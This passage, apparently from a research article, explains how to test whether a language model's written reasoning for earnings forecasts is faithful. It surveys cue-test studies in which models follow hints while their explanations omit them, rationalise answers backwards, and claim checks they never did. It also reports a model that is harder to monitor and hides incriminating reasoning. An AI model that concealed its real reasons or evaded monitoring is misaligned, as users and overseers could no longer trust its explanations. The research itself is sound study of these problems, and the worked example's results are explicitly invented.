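2. Recalculate every ratio from the accounts and discard analyses with mistakes.
3. Have people or another model judge whether each remaining analysis is favourable or unfavourable, without seeing the forecasts.
4. Let the model write 20 rationales and forecasts after each analysis.
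5. Compare the share of "increase" forecasts after favourable and unfavourable analyses of the same company, then repeat this for many companies.

Comparing the model's forecasts across the different kinds of analysis would show how much its interpretation of the ratios affects them. Using several analyses of each kind makes it less likely that one odd phrase explains the result. To test the calculations, the researcher could delete them and keep the interpretation, or delete the interpretation and keep the calculations, and record how often the model restores what is missing.

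Access to the model limits which of these tests are possible:

| Method | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Deletion, truncation, inserted errors, paraphrasing | The full reasoning and a way to give the model an altered version |
| Resampling | The same, plus the ability to make the model continue from the middle of its own text |
| Scores based on log probability | Probabilities for text that the researcher supplies |
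| Blocking attention | The model's weights |

Only blocking attention strictly requires open weights. Wei and colleagues describe AttriCoT as a black-box method, but it can't work with a service that returns only text, without probabilities. With a closed model, a researcher could send the accounts and an altered analysis as a new message and ask for a forecast. The analysis would then be part of the model's input, and the model might give it more or less weight than reasoning it had written itself.

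GPT-4 wrote its ratio analysis without a separate stage of reasoning, but a newer model may reach its forecast in hidden reasoning before it writes the trend analysis, ratio analysis and rationale for the user. Changing the visible ratio analysis would leave the hidden reasoning unchanged. For such a model, the researcher has to be able to read and change all of the reasoning, which in practice usually means using an open model.

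To find out whether the ratio analysis also makes forecasts more accurate, the researcher has to compare both sets of forecasts with the outcomes Y. Let d be the share of companies for which the forecasts with and without the ratio analysis differ, and w the share of those cases in which the forecast with the analysis is right. Since exactly one of two opposite forecasts is right, the ratio analysis changes accuracy by

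d × (2w − 1).

If a part of the reasoning changes the forecast for 15 percent of companies, and the new forecast is right in 60 percent of those cases, that part adds 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, to accuracy. If the new forecast is right in half of those cases, the part adds nothing, however often it changes the forecast.

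## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Editing the ratio analysis can show that it affects the forecast, but not that it gives the model's real reasons. To check the reasons, researchers have to know at least one cause of the forecast from a source other than the text, so they usually supply a cause themselves.

### Adding a cue and looking for it in the reasoning

The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with an added cue that points to one particular answer. If the answer moves to the suggested one, the cue probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the written reasoning says so:

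acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all switched answers.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to Turpin and colleagues (2023). They gave language models questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and added cues such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

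Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. They used six kinds of cue on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Models rewarded in training for exploiting such cues used them more often but acknowledged them in less than 2 percent of cases.

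Non-reasoning models are worse than reasoning models at reporting what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

Young's own study covers twelve open reasoning models and 498 questions from the same two collections. The five cues that consisted of added text changed the answer in about a third of cases (10,276 of 29,880). Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue, and found that the reasoning acknowledged this dependence 69.7 percent of the time overall. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

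The three published acknowledgment rates for DeepSeek-R1 are 39, 59 and, in Young's study, 75 percent. Young suggests that his rate is higher than Chen and colleagues' because his cues were more explicit and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the model may also have changed. Each rate applies only to the model, cues and judge used to measure it.

The choice of judge makes a large difference. Young also used a second procedure that accepted any reasoning containing telltale phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

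| Cue | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question includes an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
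| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the closest of these to an analyst's opinion. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but in almost half the cases Claude did not think the text presented the opinion as a reason for the answer. A reader might easily take such a mention for politeness.

Neither a model's size nor the length of its reasoning explains much of the difference in how often models acknowledge cues. The number of parameters used per token accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in Young's rates. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest reasoning (a median of 3,818 tokens) and acknowledged 56.9 percent of cues, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote 951 tokens and acknowledged 84.9 percent. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the cue, but this is compatible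 with Young's result because they compared answers rather than whole models.

Whether a model acknowledges a cue may also depend on whether the cue is helpful. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful cues in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A model given a useful tip about a company might likewise not mention it.

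### Contradictory reasons without a planted cue

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unstated influences without adding hints such as a professor's opinion or a stolen answer key. Ordinary forecasting prompts don't contain such hints either. They asked fifteen models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out later than another, then the same question with the films swapped. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

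Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers called a pair unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of that type;
- the correct answer to the question it did worse on went against this lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of contradictions, at 13.49 percent of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had 0.04 percent, or two pairs. Claude's rate rose slightly with a much larger reasoning budget. It declined to answer less often and sometimes made up reasons for answering yes or no. Within each model, though, the length of the reasoning had almost no correlation with the rate of contradictions.

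These percentages are much lower than the failure rates in cue tests, partly because the cue-test rates are percentages of only the answers that switched. In Young's study, about 30 percent of the switched answers came without an acknowledgment, but these were only 10 percent of all answers to questions with a text cue.

In one example, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When the researchers swapped the two places, it changed its reasoning, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and usually answered no again, which was now wrong.

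Swapping the places may also change which facts the model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs (the median across eight models), the model changed a fact, such as a release date, without changing its line of argument. But in 18 percent it kept the facts and changed only the argument, which a difference in recall can't explain.

The reversed question would suit earnings forecasts because the prompt already contains the facts. A researcher could ask "Will earnings rise?" and, in separate runs, "Will earnings fail to rise?" Suppose the model answers yes in 70 of 100 runs to the first and in 45 of 100 to the second. The two shares should total 100 percent but total 115, so the model leans towards yes. If it also stresses the wider operating margin in the first case and the lower current ratio in the second, the wording of the question influenced its choice of ratios. Each analysis could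 still be accurate and reasonable on its own, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that unfaithfulness is harder to detect when several arguments are valid.

They also found cases where a model described more work than its reasoning showed. On a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its final answer was correct. Similarly, a model forecasting earnings might write that it weighed all the ratios when its reasoning covers only some of them.

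### An addition traced inside the model

Both kinds of test infer a cause from the model's answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) instead compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal steps with what the model wrote.

They used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. It replaces parts of the model that are hard to interpret with a large set of components called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers trace which features strengthen or weaken others as the model produces an answer, and draw a diagram of the most important links. The diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by suppressing a group of features in that model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

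Researchers found that the model computed 36 + 59 by two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 indicated that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to calculate them through a different process.

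A ratio analysis also consists of arithmetic with an explanation, but the addition example is only partly comparable. The model answered "95" before it described its method, so the description could not have influenced the answer. In the stepwise earnings prompt, the ratios come before the forecast and could influence it. The model also misdescribed only how it added the numbers, not which numbers it used. An analyst who reads "60 / 500 = 12 percent" needs to know whether the figure is right and whether it affected the forecast, but how the model did the division hardly matters.

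In a more relevant example from the same researchers, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not calculate the cosine. The user said in the prompt that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote down 0.8 as the cosine, and the internal trace showed that it had got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and kept to the correct answer whatever the prompt suggested.

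A ratio analysis that works backwards from an analyst's opinion would look just as orderly. But Lindsey and colleagues chose these prompts with a good idea of what they would find. The method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it can't explain why the model attended to the suggested answer. They did not trace a financial ratio or a forecast.

### When leaving out a cue is harmless

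No explanation can include everything that affected an answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. They ran the usual cue test on three small models with general-knowledge and science questions. In every setting, at least 80 percent of the switched answers failed the test.

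They then examined the failures with two other tests. In the first, replacing the whole reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent for one model. In the second, they altered a model's weights so that it unlearned one step of its reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

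Both checks measure causal influence. They are good evidence that reasoning can matter even when it doesn't mention a cue, but they don't show that such reasoning states the real reason.

Zaman and Srivastava also had each model explain its answer many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the cue. If explanations omit the cue only because they are selective, more attempts should eventually produce a mention. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90 percent at k = 16 for one model and stayed below 50 percent for the other two. For cues hidden in metadata or in the format of the examples, it hardly rose.

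The 90 percent is less reassuring than it sounds. If each explanation has a probability q of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁶,

which reaches 90 percent when q is only 13 percent. The model is then able to mention the cue, but someone who reads a single analysis would still miss it about seven times out of eight.

Zaman and Srivastava's last argument uses causal mediation analysis, which separates the cue's influence through the written text from its influence that bypasses the text. They found that reasoning which never mentioned the cue could still transmit part of its effect. For example, an analyst's pessimism might lead a model to dwell on a company's thinner cushion, and that passage might then lower the forecast. The passage would be a real cause of the forecast even though it didn't mention the analyst's pessimism.

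*Faithfulness* can refer to three properties, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats as logically independent: the reasoning contains enough information to support the answer, the reasoning includes everything from the prompt that mattered, and the answer depends on the reasoning. For example, an answer can depend on reasoning that omits something important from the prompt.

The harm an omission does depends on what the reader would do with the missing information. Leaving out one of several ratios that all point to higher earnings does an analyst little harm. But if the forecast follows an arbitrary opinion that the written reasoning doesn't mention, the analyst gains false confidence in the accounts.

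### When the model needs the written steps

Another reply is that most cue tests use questions a model can answer without writing anything, so its reasoning may only justify an answer it has already reached. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, the model has to put its working in the text, where a reader can find it. In their experiments, monitoring worked almost perfectly on such tasks.

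Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that this is not enough. In one task, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and had the model write at least 1,000 pieces of reasoning with and without it. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis when it had to answer without reasoning first.

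Let p₁ be the share of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the share without it. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of correct diagnoses in which the fact must have played a part. If the model is right 50 percent of the time with the fact and 40 percent without it, R is 20 percent. Reasoning that discloses its main influences should then present the fact as a reason in at least 20 percent of the correct cases. This assumes that removing the fact doesn't open up new ways of reaching the correct answer, and that a fact with a sizeable effect is important enough to mention.

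R was 19 percent on average for the patient's sex and 24 percent for a note on whether there was a query about the patient taking thyroxine. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its written reasoning, even though it needed that reasoning to reach the diagnosis.

A model might use its written reasoning for one part of a task and add the influence of a fact such as the patient's sex separately at the end. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning the model had written without seeing the fact, cut it off where the model had settled on an answer, and put the fact back into the prompt. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine note. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't give the fact as a reason.

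They expect disclosure to improve when a model must spend many consecutive steps on the influence itself, but they have not tested this. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems.

A model doesn't strictly need written steps to forecast earnings, because there are only two possible answers and it will rarely give either one less than a 1 percent chance without reasoning. GPT-4 could also forecast with the simple prompt, but it was 8 percentage points more accurate with the stepwise prompt, so the two prompts must have led to different forecasts for at least 8 percent of companies. The written analysis probably affected some forecasts, but in any single case it could be a justification of a first guess.

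A forecast of earnings per share to the nearest cent would suit the stricter test better, because a model that answers immediately is unlikely to arrive at any given figure. Even then, the thyroid results suggest that the written reasoning could leave out something important.

### When users see only a summary

Some commercial services show only a summary S of the model's reasoning R. The summary can still carry predictive signal. A researcher could turn many summaries into embeddings and test whether they help predict the outcome Y or the forecast F.

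Editing the summary can't test its causal influence on the original forecast, because the model does not read the summary before forecasting. Pasting the summary into a new prompt only tests its effect as input.

A summary may misrepresent the model's reasoning, and the reasoning may misrepresent the process that produced the forecast, so the summary's faithfulness depends on both steps. If the reasoning mentions a cue in 80 percent of cases and the summary keeps 40 percent of those mentions, the summary mentions the cue in 0.80 × 0.40 = 32 percent of cases. A researcher who sees only the summaries can't tell whether a missing mention was absent from the reasoning or dropped from the summary.

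Young's results give an idea of how much can be left out, although he compared the reasoning with the model's final answer, not with a summary. A keyword search found signs of the cue in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A keyword search also can't distinguish an acknowledgment from a passing mention.

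A cue test is still useful when only a summary of the reasoning is available. If the cue changes the forecast and the summaries rarely mention it, users can't rely on the summaries to reveal such influences. The full reasoning might not reveal them either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

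### A cue test for an earnings forecast

No published study seems to have run a cue test on forecasts based on financial ratios. *Fin-Bias* (2026) is the nearest experiment. It gave models analysts' reports with the investment rating in the first sentence, as well as versions with that sentence deleted or the rating replaced by a false one. In one published case, a Llama 3 model followed the analyst's rating, and its reasoning reflected that rating. Without the sentence, the model chose a different rating and argued more independently. The false ratings make a better test than the real ones, because a real rating is relevant information and following it is not necessarily a mistake.

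*Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that models differ in their preferences for a company's sector, size and recent share-price trend. Removing names from the accounts would not hide a company's size, so size could influence an earnings forecast even without a planted cue.

For the running case, a researcher could use the invented company with the wider operating margin and the lower current ratio. The cue is a sentence placed before the accounts: "An analyst who has not seen these figures expects earnings to fall." In a second version, the analyst expects earnings to rise. For each prompt, the model writes its trend analysis, ratio analysis, rationale and forecast 200 times. People then judge which ratio the analysis treats as more important, without seeing the forecast or any sentence that mentions the analyst. All the results below are invented.

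| | No opinion | "Expects earnings to fall" | "Expects earnings to rise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "decrease" | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 44 of 200 |
| Ratio analysis gives most weight to the lower current ratio | 56 of 200 | 96 of 200 | 40 of 200 |

The pessimistic opinion raises the share of "decrease" forecasts from 30 to 50 percent. The margin of error on this difference is about 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio analysis changes to fit the opinion, even if every ratio in it is still correct.

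Suppose that 12 of the 100 "decrease" forecasts in the middle column come with text that gives the analyst's opinion as a reason. The measure from Bürger and colleagues gives

R = (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 0.40,

so the opinion contributed to at least 40 of these 100 forecasts. At least 28 of them therefore didn't disclose it.

The researcher needs to run each prompt repeatedly. With only one run of each, the answer would switch from "increase" without the opinion to "decrease" with it 0.70 × 0.50 = 35 percent of the time. But two runs without the opinion would differ in the same way 0.70 × 0.30 = 21 percent of the time, so more than half of the apparent switches would have happened anyway. Young largely avoided this problem by using questions with four possible answers and settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable.

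The researcher can also find out whether the opinion worked through the analysis by exchanging the texts:

1. Take the trend and ratio analyses written after the pessimistic opinion and delete any sentence about the analyst. Attach them to the prompt without the opinion, and let the model write a new rationale and forecast. Suppose 44 percent of the forecasts are "decrease".
2. Take the analyses written without an opinion, attach them to the prompt with the pessimistic opinion, and do the same. Suppose 34 percent are "decrease".

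The analysis alone accounts for 14 of the 20 points of difference from the original 30 percent, and the opinion alone accounts for 4. The remaining 2 points appear only when both are present. Measuring such small effects to within about 3 points would take roughly 2,000 runs of each version.

In this example, the ratio analysis strongly affects the forecast and describes the company correctly, but it misleads the reader about why the model gave so much weight to the lower current ratio.

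The effect would probably vary from company to company. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning is more likely on questions where the model has only a weak initial belief. Many earnings forecasts are questions like this, so a cue test should include both companies on which the model is nearly undecided and companies on which it almost always gives the same answer, with separate results for each group.
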